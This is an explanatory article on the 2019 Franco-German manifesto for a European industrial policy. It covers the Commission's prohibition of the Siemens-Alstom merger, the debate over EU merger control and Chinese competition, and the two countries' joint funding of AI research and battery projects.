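# The 2019 Franco-German manifesto for a European industrial policy

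## The blocked Siemens-Alstom merger and what the manifesto proposed

The Franco-German manifesto for a European industrial policy is a four-page document that the economy ministers of Germany and France presented in Berlin on 19 February 2019. The two governments wanted the European Union to invest jointly in new technologies, loosen its merger rules and defend its companies against unfair foreign competition. Thirteen days earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had blocked Siemens, a German engineering group, from taking over the French train maker Alstom. Supporters of the deal had hoped it would create a European champion, a company large enough to compete with the biggest American and Chinese firms. The argument over the merger rules continued after both ministers had left office.

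Peter Altmaier, a Christian Democrat close to Chancellor Angela Merkel, was Germany's minister for economic affairs and energy. Bruno Le Maire had been France's economy and finance minister since 2017. Margrethe Vestager, a former Danish economy minister, had been the EU's competition commissioner since 2014 and announced the decision to block the Siemens-Alstom merger.

### How the EU controls mergers

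Under the EU Merger Regulation (Regulation 139/2004), large companies need the Commission's approval before they combine. The Siemens-Alstom deal fell under it because the two companies together had a worldwide turnover above €5 billion and each sold more than €250 million a year within the EU. A national authority would have handled the case instead if each company had made more than two-thirds of its EU sales in the same member state, but they did not.

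The European Commission's published decision, *Case M.8677* (2019), records each stage of the case. The companies announced their plan on 26 September 2017. Siemens would put its rail business into Alstom and receive at least 50.67% of the shares in return. Informal talks with the Commission began within days, and the companies formally notified the deal on 8 June 2018. Most deals win approval in the short first phase after notification, when officials question customers and competitors, but on 13 July the Commission declared that it had serious doubts about this one and opened an in-depth investigation. It suspended the deadline for four weeks in August because the companies had not handed over documents it had requested. On 29 October it sent them a Statement of Objections, the formal list of competition problems to which merging companies may reply.

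The legal test is whether a merger would "significantly impede effective competition", in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position. To apply it, the Commission first defines the relevant market, meaning the products and geographic area within which it measures how much competition the merger removes. It then considers what might offset that loss, such as remaining rivals, likely new entrants or customers with enough bargaining power to resist a price rise. The companies may also argue that efficiencies, such as lower costs or more innovation, would outweigh the harm. The Commission explains its approach in its Merger Guidelines, which it can change without new legislation.

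Industrial strategy is not a separate factor in this test. The competition lawyers Nourry and Rabinowitz point out in *European champions* that the Merger Regulation has no clause for weighing the public interest at EU level. A member state may block a merger to protect public security, media plurality or the soundness of its financial firms, but it cannot authorise one on these grounds.

When the Commission finds a problem, the companies can offer a remedy, a change to the deal that must remove the problem completely. The companies have to design the remedy, though the Commission has to prove the harm. Officials prefer the sale of a whole business that can stand on its own to licences or promises about future conduct. They ask customers and rivals to comment on the offer and consult the national competition authorities before the Commission decides. In this case the Advisory Committee on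 Mergers (2019), in which 14 member states took part, agreed with the Commission's definitions of the relevant product markets.

The European Commission rarely prohibits mergers. Vestager (2019), in *Statement by Commissioner Vestager on the proposed acquisition of Alstom by Siemens*, counted more than 3,000 approvals and nine prohibitions over ten years. Two of the nine, Siemens-Alstom and a takeover in the rolled copper industry, came on the day of her statement. Nourry and Rabinowitz count 29 prohibitions among 7,289 deals notified since 1990, or 0.4%, and add that including deals that companies abandoned because a refusal was likely would not raise the figure much. These counts cannot include mergers that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal. Still, they make it hard to describe EU merger control as a general bar to large European companies.

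### The decision of 6 February 2019

By February 2019 the Commission had dropped its objections on regional trains, automated metros and rail electrification, and it thought that a sale the companies had offered could in principle resolve its concerns about metro signalling. It still objected on high-speed trains and on mainline signalling, the equipment on board and beside the track that keeps trains from colliding.

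The companies wanted the Commission to treat all single-deck trains capable of 250 km/h or more as one market. The Commission also examined trains of 300 km/h and above separately, and found that the merger would harm competition under either definition. It concluded that the geographic market was at least Europe-wide, and left open whether it was the whole world except China, Japan and South Korea, where it found that foreign suppliers face insurmountable barriers. Its analysis of signalling concentrated on ETCS, the common European standard that is replacing the older national systems. The market shares below are ranges because the exact figures are business secrets.

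| Market (value of orders, 2008–2018) | Alstom | Siemens | Together | Largest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high-speed trains (300 km/h and above), Europe | 50–60% | 10–20% | 70–80% | Hitachi-Ansaldo, 10–20% |
| Very high-speed trains, world without China, Japan and South Korea | 50–60% | 10–20% | 60–70% | Talgo, 10–20% |
| High-speed trains (250–299 km/h), Europe | 10–20% | 40–50% | 60–70% | Bombardier and Stadler, 10–20% each |
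| ETCS on-board units, Europe | 50–60% | 10–20% | 70–80% | Bombardier, 10–20% |
| ETCS trackside equipment added to existing signalling, Europe | 10–20% | 20–30% | 30–40% | Thales and Ansaldo, 10–20% each |

Competition authorities often summarise such figures in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage market shares. A merger of companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*. For very high-speed trains in Europe, even the lowest shares in the ranges give a rise of 2 × 50 × 10 = 1,000 points. The Commission treats an index above 2,000 combined with a rise above 250 as a warning sign. In fast trains, the merger far exceeded both thresholds under every definition of the market.

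The trackside figure is the weakest in the table, and the companies argued that a share of 30–40% is not dominance. The Commission answered that they held 50–60% of the contracts open to competition, but conceded that this might be too high because it was based on tenders known to the companies. Its case was much stronger in Britain, where the merged company would have had a monopoly on interlocking equipment. This equipment prevents signals and points from putting two trains on conflicting routes, and smaller contractors such as Atkins buy it from Siemens or Alstom to bid against them.

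Market shares alone do not show how hard two companies compete, so the Commission also reviewed a decade of tenders. When Alstom lost a contract for on-board units, Siemens had usually won it, and vice versa. For high-speed trains, the state operators of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Switzerland had awarded every tender since 2008 to their home supplier. The investigation found one clear case of a customer switching suppliers, when Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel, moved from Alstom to Siemens in 2010.

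The companies promised efficiencies worth €470 million, mainly from cheaper purchasing, lower overheads and combined research. They said the figure came from a "preliminary and high-level assessment" made before they announced the deal, and the Commission could not verify it. Much of the saving would have been in fixed costs, which have little effect on the price of a bid. Some would have come from ending competing research projects, which the Commission counted as a possible harm.

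### The question of Chinese entry

The main argument for the merger was competition from CRRC, the Chinese state-controlled train maker. If CRRC was about to enter Europe, losing one European competitor would matter less. Vestager replied that more than 90% of CRRC's activities were in China. No Chinese supplier had ever taken part in a European signalling tender or delivered a very high-speed train outside China, although CRRC had sold metro systems in the United States. She saw no prospect of Chinese entry in the foreseeable future.

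The European Commission explained in its full decision that CRRC had no high-speed train that met European technical standards and had not applied to have one certified. CRRC had also recently failed to qualify as a bidder for HS2, the new British high-speed line. Of the train operators that answered the Commission's questions, 85% had never let a company bid if it had not already sold such trains in Europe. Officials also noted that Alstom had forecast the arrival of Chinese competitors during a 2010 merger case, but almost a decade later none had entered the high-speed train market to any material extent.

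The companies and the Commission disagreed about how far ahead to look for new competitors. Under the Merger Guidelines, a new entrant normally counted only if it would arrive within two years. Siemens and Alstom asked for five to ten years, because tenders for fast trains are infrequent. The Commission thought infrequent tenders were a reason not to extend the period. Operators keep these trains for 30 to 40 years, so a railway that overpays in the next tender lives with the result for decades. Train manufacturers, including CRRC itself, all expected CRRC to need more than five years to become a credible bidder in Europe. Siemens and Alstom pointed out that customers expected it to take three to five. The time frame became one of the ministers' targets because an estimate of three to five years fails a two-year test but passes a ten-year one. The Commission did consider the longer period,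 though, and concluded that entry was too uncertain even over ten years.

### Why the remedies failed

Siemens and Alstom made their formal offer on 12 December 2018, the last permitted day. It contained two alternatives for very high-speed trains. Under the first, a buyer would get the rights to the current generation of Siemens' Velaro train and a licence for parts of its successor, exclusive in Europe only until the end of 2023. The package included no factories or research sites and at most 31 engineers, while a competitor told the Commission that a single project takes 100 to 150. The train's control system was obsolete, so the buyer would have had to fit its own or rely on the merged company for a replacement. The second alternative was Alstom's Pendolino, a slower train. Companies that commented on the offer said that turning it into a very high-speed model could cost as much as developing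 a new one.

The signalling offer was even harder to follow. It combined Siemens' on-board business with parts of Alstom's trackside business, some of which would be sold and others only licensed. Alstom would have kept all but one of the staff who develop its signalling platforms. The companies revised their proposals on 9 and 25 January 2019, both after the deadline. The Commission may accept a late offer only if it clearly solves the whole problem without another round of consultation.

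Siemens (2019) maintained that the remedies were extensive and answered every concern, and that strong interest from established European companies proved them viable. Four competitors did write to express interest in the Velaro package, and three followed up with non-binding offers. But a company may want a set of patents and designs at the right price without being able to build a rival train from them, and the Commission did not think it could assume that the eventual buyer would have the factories. In December 2018 the Dutch competition authority, ACM (2018), had already published an open letter to the Commission whose signatories wrote that the very high-speed offer "falls well short of what is required". A merger between large train makers could pass with a better offer. In 2020 the Commission approved Alstom's combination with Bombardier after the companies offered remedies for both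 fast trains and signalling.

### What the ministers asked for

*A Franco-German Manifesto for a European industrial policy* (French Ministry of the Economy, 2019) never mentions Siemens or Alstom. Its 14 proposals fall under three pillars. The first is investment in innovation, including artificial intelligence and batteries. The second is a change to the regulatory framework, which includes the merger proposals. Under the third, protection, the ministers asked all member states to screen foreign investment and called for stronger world trade rules against subsidies. They also wanted reciprocity in public procurement, so that foreign bidders' home markets would be open to European companies.

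In the second pillar, the ministers wrote that competition rules are essential but "need to be revised" so that European companies can compete in the world. They then listed five options that France and Germany "suggest examining".

One of the manifesto's proposals is for merger reviews to give more weight to state control of companies and to the subsidies they receive. The ministers did not explain how this would work. Presumably a European merger would look less harmful if the Commission recognised that a subsidised foreign rival can survive losses that would drive a private company out of a market.

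The next option bears most directly on the Siemens-Alstom decision. The ministers wanted the Merger Guidelines to take greater account of global competition, potential future competition and a longer time frame, to give the Commission more flexibility when it assesses relevant markets. They added that this "could entail" amending Regulation 139/2004. That would be much harder than changing the guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite alone, because a new regulation needs the agreement of the member states. A wider and longer view probably would not have saved this merger either. The companies' combined share of very high-speed trains was 60–70% even across the open part of the world market, and the Commission had already considered a ten-year horizon.

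The manifesto's boldest proposal was to "consider whether" companies or governments (the text does not specify which) should have a right of appeal to the Council, where the ministers of the member states meet and decide. The Council could then ultimately override the Commission in well-defined cases and under strict conditions. The manifesto defined neither the cases nor the conditions, and its wording might have allowed the Council to overturn an approval as well as a prohibition. Germany already had a ministerial override. Its economy minister can authorise a merger that the national competition authority has blocked if an overriding public interest justifies it. Nourry and Rabinowitz count nine such authorisations since 1973, six of them with conditions.

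The two remaining options have little to do with mergers. The first concerns Important Projects of Common European Interest (IPCEIs), cross-border projects that several states may subsidise under special EU state-aid rules. The ministers praised the instrument but found it very complex to use, and thought it "may be appropriate" to simplify the rules. They also wanted to explore the temporary involvement of "public actors" in specific sectors at particular moments. This could include a state taking a stake in a company for a few years, though the text does not explicitly propose that. At the launch, Altmaier said that there were no current plans for state holdings in the battery venture the two countries announced that day, according to DW's *Germany, France seek new EU antitrust rules* (2019).

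In the manifesto, the ministers committed themselves to very little on competition policy beyond the claim that the rules had to change. Le Maire was far blunter in person, telling the audience in Berlin that there is sometimes "nothing more stupid than European rules". Some of the reporting was closer to his speech than to the document. *Franco-German manifesto for a European industrial policy capable of meeting challenges*, by the Brussels news service Agence Europe, described an explicit request to revise the Merger Regulation, although the ministers had written only that an amendment might be necessary. Altmaier's remarks were closer to the text. He said that France and Germany should not decide alone when and how to change the rules, and would first talk to the other member states, the European Parliament and the Commission.

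## The ministers' case, Vestager's case and the evidence between them

### The ministers' case

Altmaier and Le Maire thought the EU was holding its companies to rules that many of their foreign competitors did not face. In the text that the French Ministry of the Economy released, they wrote that there was "no regulatory global level playing field" and that none would come "any time soon". They did not see how a company that operates mainly in Europe could compete fairly with companies that some other governments subsidise heavily. They still wanted the EU to press for better global rules, but thought it had to let its companies grow in the meantime.

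Their main statistic was that only five of the world's 40 biggest companies were European. They did not say whether they meant biggest by sales or by market value. The figure is also weak evidence against merger control, because companies can be missing from such a list for other reasons. Altmaier had described one such reason two weeks earlier in the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy's *National Industrial Strategy 2030* (2019), a draft he signed the day before the Siemens-Alstom decision. He wrote that successful German start-ups turn to American venture capital once they reach a certain size and gradually become American companies.

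The draft also makes a fuller argument for size. Altmaier wrote that a country without companies above a "critical mass" loses access to part of the world market, since only large companies build large airliners and some railway projects cost $30 billion or more. In his view, useful mergers often fail because competition law focuses on national and regional markets. He wanted to make mergers easier where size is "an absolute necessity for entrepreneurial success", but conceded that the state is not in principle the better entrepreneur. Many German economists still disliked the draft. *Germany's new industrial policy* (ifo, 2019) accused him of confusing size with competitiveness. *Industrial policy* (Bofinger, 2019) was more sympathetic and called for reviving the idea at European level with a greener purpose.

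Railways were the ministers' best example. According to AFP figures that the news site Rappler published, CRRC had annual revenues of €26 billion, while Siemens' train business, Alstom and the Canadian company Bombardier each took in about €8 billion. Altmaier asked on the eve of the decision whether aviation, railways and banking were not markets to judge globally. The choice matters because a company that dominates Europe may have a modest share of the world. Le Maire asked whether Europeans wanted their single market to become "a supermarket for all the major powers", a line that AFP reported in BSS's *Is EU competition law outdated in the age of China?*

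Le Maire also had a way for the Commission to avoid the difficult task of predicting competition years ahead. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, he and the German finance minister, Olaf Scholz, proposed that the Commission approve mergers meant to create European champions and impose conditions later if competition problems appeared. But if the expected foreign competition didn't emerge, the Commission would have to recreate a competitor from a company that had already combined its factories and engineers.

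Merkel supported the ministers in public. On the day of the manifesto she said the EU's position on competition made her doubt whether Europe could produce "global players", but added that other Europeans would have to agree before the law could change, according to the Associated Press' *Germany’s Merkel suggests rethink of EU competition policy*. In June she told German industrialists that it was "rash" to claim China would not be active in Europe within five years. The competition news service CPI, summarising a Bloomberg report, also says she complained that the Commission took no account of Chinese competition. That complaint was wrong, because the Commission had examined CRRC's prospects at length, but her doubt about the five-year forecast was reasonable.

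### Vestager's reply and her allies

Three weeks before the decision, Vestager urged her fellow commissioners to strengthen the EU's defences against Chinese state-owned companies, according to documents seen by the Financial Times and summarised by CPI. But she objected to using merger control for this purpose. In her statement of 6 February, she argued that a company without competition at home will not be competitive abroad, because nothing forces it to be innovative or efficient. Siemens and Alstom were already the two largest makers of very high-speed trains outside China. By blocking the deal, she said, the Commission had left Europe with "two rather than one global champions in rail infrastructure".

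She also held the companies responsible for the outcome, since they could have merged if they had offered adequate remedies. She recommended countering subsidies and closed markets with stronger world trade rules, screening of foreign investment, and public tenders that consider more than the lowest price and demand reciprocity. The ministers asked for nearly the same tools in the third part of their manifesto, so the two sides disagreed much less than their speeches suggested. They differed over whether Europe should also accept less competition at home while it waited for those tools to work. In an interview reported in Sharecast's *Vestager warns against weakening EU merger rules over Siemens-Alstom case*, Vestager called fair competition a "very strategic choice" and told the ministers to be aware of the consequences of changing it.

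The national competition authorities that took a public position supported Vestager. The heads of the British, Belgian, Spanish and Dutch authorities signed the December 2018 letter published by ACM, in which they called the expected loss of competition "both widespread and very significant". They wrote that concerns this serious typically require the full sale of one of the two overlapping businesses. Altmaier also lacked the support of Germany's own authority, which told the Commission in a confidential letter that it completely shared the Commission's reservations, according to CPI, citing the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung.

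A few days after the decision, Massimo Motta, a former chief competition economist at the Commission, and Martin Peitz wrote an open letter, *Europe needs more, not less, competition*, which more than 40 economists signed. The signatories argued that Siemens and Alstom were already large enough to enjoy economies of scale, and that nobody had publicly explained what further savings a merger would bring. Without such savings, the merged company could earn more by charging more, but it would be less competitive. They added that railway operators should have been the first to welcome the merger if it promised better or cheaper trains, yet they strongly opposed it. The operators' opposition is good evidence about prices in Europe but weaker evidence about the ministers' long-term worry, because an operator that can buy cheap Chinese trains has little reason to care whether a European manufacturer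 survives.

The day after the manifesto appeared, Tomaso Duso of the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin) objected that a few corporations were already becoming too powerful in many markets. In *Germany and France should defend European competition policy, not attack it!*, Duso (2019) predicted that companies shielded from competition would become less innovative, and wanted Europe to train "agile Davids" instead of "weak Goliaths". In April, 92 competition lawyers and economists defended the existing system in a letter to the Financial Times. In *Today in the FT*, Lamadrid (2019), one of the signatories, praised the system as "based only on the law and on the facts".

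Smaller member states had their own reason to worry, since they would buy the champions' products but be home to few of them. Ireland's business minister told the Irish parliament in a written answer in March that EU competition law "is working well" (Oireachtas, 2019). She added that neither Paris nor Berlin had officially sent her the manifesto. The Irish Times' *France and Germany seek veto on commission competition decisions* reported that diplomats saw little support for it elsewhere. The *Position Paper on National and European Champions in Merger Control* (2019) from BWB, Austria's competition authority, warned that companies from small states would have to compete with the new champions or pay their prices. It also questioned what made the champions national, as investors outside Germany owned about 70% of Siemens. The ministers had wider support on industrial policy in general, as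 eighteen governments had backed a vaguer statement in the same direction in December 2018.

### Would Chinese rivals arrive?

Vestager based her 2019 forecast partly on the fact that no Chinese company had delivered a very high-speed train abroad, but CRRC did so within five years. Railway Gazette reported that CRRC unveiled the first of 11 trains for Indonesia's Jakarta-Bandung line in August 2022 and called them its first high-speed exports. CRRC (2023) announced the last shipment the following May. Service on the 142 km line began on 17 October 2023 with trains that can run at 350 km/h, according to KrASIA's *Completion of Jakarta-Bandung high-speed railway marks milestone in Indonesia-China ties*.

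The Indonesian order gave CRRC the foreign reference it had lacked, but it is weak evidence of whether CRRC could compete in Europe. An Indonesian-Chinese company is responsible for the line, which follows Chinese technical standards throughout. In 2019 the Commission doubted that CRRC could certify a train under European standards and persuade European operators to let it bid, and the Indonesian order did not require CRRC to do either.

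CRRC did enter the European market for slower trains. It bought the German manufacturer Vossloh Locomotives and won an order for urban rail vehicles in Porto, according to the trade site RailTarget. In Austria, the private operator Westbahn runs a CRRC train with a top speed of 200 km/h. Industriemagazin's *Der Panda am Wiener Westbahnhof* describes it as a test case for Siemens, Alstom and the rest of the European industry. CRRC's *Co-Creating Future Transit Value* (2026) advertised three new vehicles at the Berlin rail fair in September 2026.

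CRRC's bids for public contracts came closest to what the ministers had feared. Bulgaria wanted 20 electric trains with 15 years of maintenance, at an estimated cost of 1.2 billion leva. Railway Gazette reported that the Spanish manufacturer Talgo bid 1.22 billion and CRRC 607 million. The European Commission (2024) opened an investigation under the new EU law on foreign subsidies, and CRRC withdrew.

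A second case, in Lisbon, went further. CRRC was to supply light rail vehicles to a consortium led by the Portuguese builder Mota-Engil. The European Commission announced an investigation in *Commission opens in-depth investigation into construction of Lisbon railway line* (2025). In April 2026 it found that Chinese subsidies had given the consortium "an unfair competitive advantage", the news agency Lusa (2026) reported. Belov, Savenkova and Stolchnev (2026) write in *Brussels closes the door on CRRC in Lisbon* that the subsidies had enabled the consortium to submit the lowest bid. The Commission allowed the consortium to stay in the tender on condition that it replaced CRRC with the Polish manufacturer PESA. Rogers, Berestecka and Tsochatzidis (2026), in *Lisbon Metro Tender cleared under the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation*, describe this condition as the first of its kind. China's chamber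 of commerce objected that CRRC's share of the contract was below 10% and that the Commission had not justified excluding it.

So Merkel was right that Chinese manufacturers would soon compete in Europe, and the ministers were right about subsidies. But none of these European deals was for very high-speed trains or mainline signalling, where the Commission had found the merger harmful. The Commission had not objected to the merger in metros, where CRRC was already selling abroad in 2019. The merger also seems unlikely to have helped in Bulgaria, because the combined company would have had to halve its price to match CRRC, whereas an investigation was enough to make CRRC withdraw.

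This record is an imperfect test of the 2019 forecast, because the EU changed the conditions by acting against subsidised bids. A better test would be a European tender for trains of 300 km/h or more in which CRRC has a certified train and the operator lets it bid. If CRRC then made a serious offer without unlawful subsidies, the case for treating the market for fast trains as global would be much stronger. Vestager's narrower view of the market would hold if operators kept excluding CRRC or if CRRC chose not to bid.

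Alstom instead grew by buying Bombardier's train business, a purchase it completed in January 2021. On AFP's 2019 figures, the two had combined revenues of about €16 billion, slightly more than the €15.6 billion expected from Siemens and Alstom. Europe therefore got a train manufacturer of the size the ministers had wanted, and Siemens remained as a competitor. Siemens has not obviously suffered from staying separate. Evertiq's *Siemens Mobility wins over €2 billion battery train contract* (2026) reports an order for 113 battery trains and 30 years of servicing in Lower Saxony.

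Alstom had a harder time. In October 2023 its shares fell by more than a third in a day after it warned of a large cash outflow, partly because of delays to a British train programme inherited from Bombardier. It raised €1 billion from shareholders the next year. The Bombardier takeover made Alstom much larger but not obviously stronger, though one difficult takeover does not prove that large mergers fail, and Alstom might have struggled without it.

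### Do mergers make companies more competitive?

The French government's own advisers gave it a sceptical answer in 2019. Sébastien Jean, Anne Perrot and Thomas Philippon wrote a report for the Conseil d'analyse économique, a council of economists that advises the prime minister, and summarised it in a VoxEU article, *EU competition policy should not be sacrificed*. They cited research showing that a company that grows by 10% produces 10.3% to 10.8% more, so its productivity rises by 0.3% to 0.8%. If the same relationship held for a merger that doubled a company's size, productivity would rise by about 2% to 6%. That would be a useful gain, but far smaller than the price gap in Bulgaria.

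The estimate is an average, and the three economists accepted that size matters more in some industries. They named digital platforms, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others, and products with very high development costs, such as aircraft, medicines and cars. Trains may be similar to aircraft in this respect. But as Motta and his co-signatories pointed out, Siemens and Alstom were already large, so the question is how much they would have saved by doubling in size again. The companies never gave the Commission figures it could verify. Such figures are difficult to check even in deals the Commission clears. When it unconditionally cleared a joint venture between Airbus and Air France for maintaining A350 components, it found the promised efficiencies plausible but could not verify them in the first phase of its review.

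Jean, Perrot and Philippon also compared the EU with the United States, which allowed more concentration. From 2000 to 2015, prices rose 15% more in the United States than in the EU, while wages rose only 7% more. American profit margins increased, but investment fell. They attribute much of the difference to stricter competition policy in Europe. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of merger control, because the two economies differed in many other ways, but it is evidence against the idea that higher profits automatically pay for more innovation.

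They took one version of the ministers' argument more seriously. A foreign company that dominates its home market can use the profits to sell cheaply elsewhere, which hurts European exporters in third countries where EU competition law does not protect them. The authors knew of no proof that this happened on a large scale, and preferred to respond with anti-dumping cases and demands for market access rather than looser merger rules. They also noted that Chinese state companies performed significantly worse economically after Beijing merged them into larger groups. CRRC was itself formed by a merger of Chinese companies, but an average for state companies does not show how that merger turned out.

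To make merger control more flexible, they mainly suggested that the Commission more often accept promises about future conduct, which it can adapt when a market changes. This would partly meet Le Maire's wish for a dynamic approach. But the four national authorities had warned that such promises are hard to monitor, especially in signalling, where an established company can refuse competitors access to technology they need.

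More direct evidence has to come from what companies did after they merged. On 4 September 2026 the European Commission published a study of this kind by the economists Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs. They took merging companies and their rivals from the Commission's own case files and linked them to patent records and company accounts. This let them follow innovation and markups, the margin between a product's price and the cost of producing one more unit. They compared the companies with similar ones that had not been through a merger. In its simplest form, such a comparison measures

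effect = (change in the merging companies) − (change in the similar companies).

The subtraction removes changes common to both groups, such as the effects of a recession. Because the mergers took place in different years, the paper also tracks the effects by the number of years before or after each deal.

The data on rivals are particularly useful because a merged company's own markup could rise from either lower costs or higher prices. If a merger makes a company more efficient, its rivals come under pressure and their markups should fall. If it mainly removes a competitor, the rivals can raise their prices too.

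Even a precise estimate from this method would not fully answer the ministers. The Commission clears most mergers without asking for remedies because it expects little harm from them, so economists cannot tell from them what would have happened if it had approved Siemens-Alstom. Patents and markups also do not measure success in export markets. To settle this, economists would need to compare companies that merged, citing foreign competition, with similar companies that stayed separate, and follow both groups' costs, research and sales outside Europe for about a decade. If the merged companies won more business abroad without charging Europeans more, the ministers would have a strong case.

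### Who should decide?

Le Maire wanted governments to make the final decision on at least some mergers. He said at the launch that if they thought a merger particularly appropriate and the Commission opposed it, they would answer that "the countries believe that the merger should go ahead" (Rousseau, 2019, *Germany, France take aim at EU anti-trust rules in new industrial strategy*). The case for this is democratic, because a merger can affect jobs, security and technology as well as prices, and elected ministers answer to voters for the result.

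France, like Germany, already had a national ministerial override, but the rules differ. The German minister can act only if the companies apply after a prohibition, and must first consult the Monopolies Commission, an independent panel of experts. Either benefits to the economy as a whole or an overriding public interest can justify an authorisation. The French minister can act without an application and can replace an approval as well as a prohibition. After an in-depth review by the competition authority, the minister may take over the case and decide it on grounds such as industrial development, international competitiveness or employment.

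Le Maire was the first French minister to use this power. In June 2018 the French authority allowed Cofigeo, which makes tinned ready meals, to buy several brands from its competitor Agripole, provided that it sold the Zapetti brand and a factory. Le Maire took over the case and approved the purchase without requiring the sale, on conditions that protected jobs. Altmaier used the German power in August 2019, six months after the manifesto. The German authority had blocked a joint venture between the Austrian company Miba and the German company Zollern, which make bearings for large engines and other heavy machinery. The Monopolies Commission advised against authorising the venture, but Altmaier did so because he thought the companies' expertise was important for the energy transition. He required them to invest €50 million over five years.

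Le Maire was protecting jobs in a food company, and Altmaier was backing a specialised technology. Neither merger was going to produce a competitor to CRRC or Google. Ministers may have good reasons for such decisions, but the cases show how easily a power meant for exceptional circumstances can serve more ordinary industrial aims. But German ministers have rarely used their power, which shows that an override need not lead to constant intervention.

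An EU version would have been harder to limit. Duso asked who would have the right to appeal, and whether other countries would have a say when France and Germany disliked a decision. The Austrian authority cited research on the early years of EU merger control, when governments often tried to influence the Commission. They intervened more often for large companies than for small ones, and large states succeeded more often than small ones. In the Council, governments could also trade support for one another's companies, which a single national minister cannot do.

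Vestager also raised a legal difficulty. At an event in May 2019, she pointed out that companies can challenge the Commission's merger decisions in court, according to *Competition policy* by the Centre for European Reform, a think tank. The think tank asked whether companies could also take the ministers to court. The EU courts can generally review what the Council does, but judges can test a finding about market shares much more closely than a political judgment that Europe needs a larger train manufacturer.

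Research could settle part of this dispute. Economists could check whether Miba and Zollern made the promised investment and developed technology they would not otherwise have had, whether Cofigeo kept its workers, and what customers paid in both cases. Good results across all the German and French authorisations would weaken the claim that ministers mostly do favours for well-connected companies. But they would not establish how many jobs in one country justify higher prices in another, and the French and Irish governments could agree on every fact and still disagree about who should decide that.

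## Joint investment in AI, batteries and other new technologies

Vestager and the two ministers disagreed far less about public investment than about mergers. In her statement of 6 February 2019, Vestager praised the IPCEI on microelectronics that the Commission had approved in December 2018, with funding from France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom. She hoped that "more projects will follow" and mentioned one on batteries already under discussion. She saw IPCEIs as a way to follow the economist Jean Tirole's recent advice to focus industrial policy on market failures, cases where private companies invest too little on their own.

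### What the ministers promised

Altmaier and Le Maire wanted Europe "to become world leaders on Artificial Intelligence", according to the French Ministry of the Economy's text, but they set no budget for this goal. They promised a Franco-German research and innovation network to help businesses use new research in fields such as health, transport and robotics. A working group of the two economy ministries would deal with data sharing, cross-border experimental zones, the transfer of research results to businesses, and technical and ethical standards, the manifesto's only mention of ethics. The ministers did not explain the experimental zones, but companies would presumably use them to test products such as driverless vehicles in both countries under common rules. The ministers treated AI as a matter of industrial strength, a new sector that Europe had to build for itself, and did not discuss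 the technology's risks.

They also wanted the EU to take more risks with research money through the European Innovation Council, a new EU funding body. Its programme managers, advised by private experts, would have wide freedom to choose very uncertain projects that might fail. DARPA, the American military research agency, works in a similar way. The manifesto's request was to strengthen an existing scheme, since the EU was already running a pilot of the Council with €2 billion for 2019 and 2020. The Conseil des ministres franco-allemand's *Propositions conjointes sur l’Enseignement supérieur, la Recherche et l’Innovation* (2019), a paper from a joint cabinet meeting, lists the two governments' support for the pilot among their commitments from 2017 and 2018.

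The money for an IPCEI comes mainly from the participating national governments, and the Commission has to approve it first. The subsidy must not exceed the funding gap, roughly the difference between what a project costs and what the company expects to earn from it. It can pay for research and for "first industrial deployment", the step from a pilot line to a first factory, but not for ordinary mass production. Ordinary research grants usually stop well before first deployment, which is often the most expensive step. The ministers were relying on a tool with a very short record. Science|Business' *Competition commissioner spells out terms for clearing new industrial R&D partnerships* reports that the Commission had never approved a research project of this kind before the one on microelectronics.

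### A small AI network

The plan for the AI network also predated the manifesto. France and Germany had made it one of the priority projects of the Aachen Treaty, a friendship treaty they signed on 22 January 2019. They called the network a "virtual centre" because it would connect four French and six German institutes instead of creating a new institute. Four ministries signed a roadmap for it in Toulouse that October.

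At the end of 2019 the network still had no joint funding. According to Dittrich's 2019 policy paper, *In 2020, France and Germany must take AI cooperation to the next level*, the two governments would not decide on a funding scheme until October 2020. Dittrich thought both countries were good at AI research but bad at turning it into products and companies. He suggested copying an Israeli scheme in which the state covers 66% to 90% of a company's research costs and the company later repays the money. The paper's figures also show how modest European plans were at the time. The Chinese city of Tianjin had announced more than €13 billion for AI by 2030, while the whole of Germany planned to spend €3 billion by 2025.

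The research ministries opened the first joint call for projects in October 2020. ANR's *MESRI-BMBF German-French Joint Call For Proposals on “Artificial Intelligence”* (2020) offered €5 million from each side, and the winners eventually received €12 million in total, according to ActuIA. The second call, ANR's *German-French joint call for proposals on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), offered up to €7 million from each side. The official list, DLR Projektträger's *zur Deutsch-Französischen Kooperation auf dem Gebiet der Künstlichen Intelligenz (KI)*, has 29 projects from the two rounds, including 15 in the funding line that required companies to take part. The subjects include robots that learn to grasp objects, forest monitoring and railway traffic management.

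In February 2021, Altmaier's and Le Maire's ministries invited proposals for AI projects on preventing and managing crises. Agence Europe's *Franco-German call for projects on artificial intelligence* (2021) put the budget at €10 million from each country over three years. ActuIA reported that applicants could also propose work on data sharing or build on Gaia-X, a European initiative for exchanging data between cloud services under common rules. The German economy ministry, BMWK (2022), announced five winners with €17.9 million between them, and none of its project descriptions mentions Gaia-X. One project tries to detect and predict disease outbreaks, with the vaccine maker Sanofi Pasteur among its partners. Another aims to halve the energy that industrial robots use.

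Together, the three calls offered or awarded at most about €44 million. That can pay for useful research, but it is very little for two governments that wanted to lead the world. There seems to be no public report on what the ministers' working group achieved, or on whether any of the 34 projects led to a product now on sale.

### The battery factories

The two governments promised much more money for batteries. When the ministers presented the manifesto, Altmaier said Germany would contribute €1 billion and France €700 million, according to Agence Europe. Le Maire wanted the project to cover everything from lithium and cobalt mining to the finished battery, which he said made up a third to half of an electric car's value. A French source promised two factories and thousands of jobs.

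The ministers called this their first concrete project, but they had not started it with the manifesto. Green members of the German parliament were already asking about the €1 billion plan in the Bundestag's *Strategischer Ansatz der Bundesregierung für eine Batteriezellfertigung* (2019), published in January. The paper from the Toulouse meeting lists a Franco-German battery alliance among the measures of 2017 and 2018. The European Battery Alliance, a wider EU initiative, also presented the resulting IPCEI as its own work in EBA250's *EU approves €3.2 billion state aid for battery research and innovation* (2019). At most, the manifesto added political pressure and a deadline. The ministers hoped for approval in the first half of 2019 and got it in December. A second IPCEI followed just over a year later, and the European Commission gives these figures for the two:

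| | First battery IPCEI | Second battery IPCEI |
|---|---|---|
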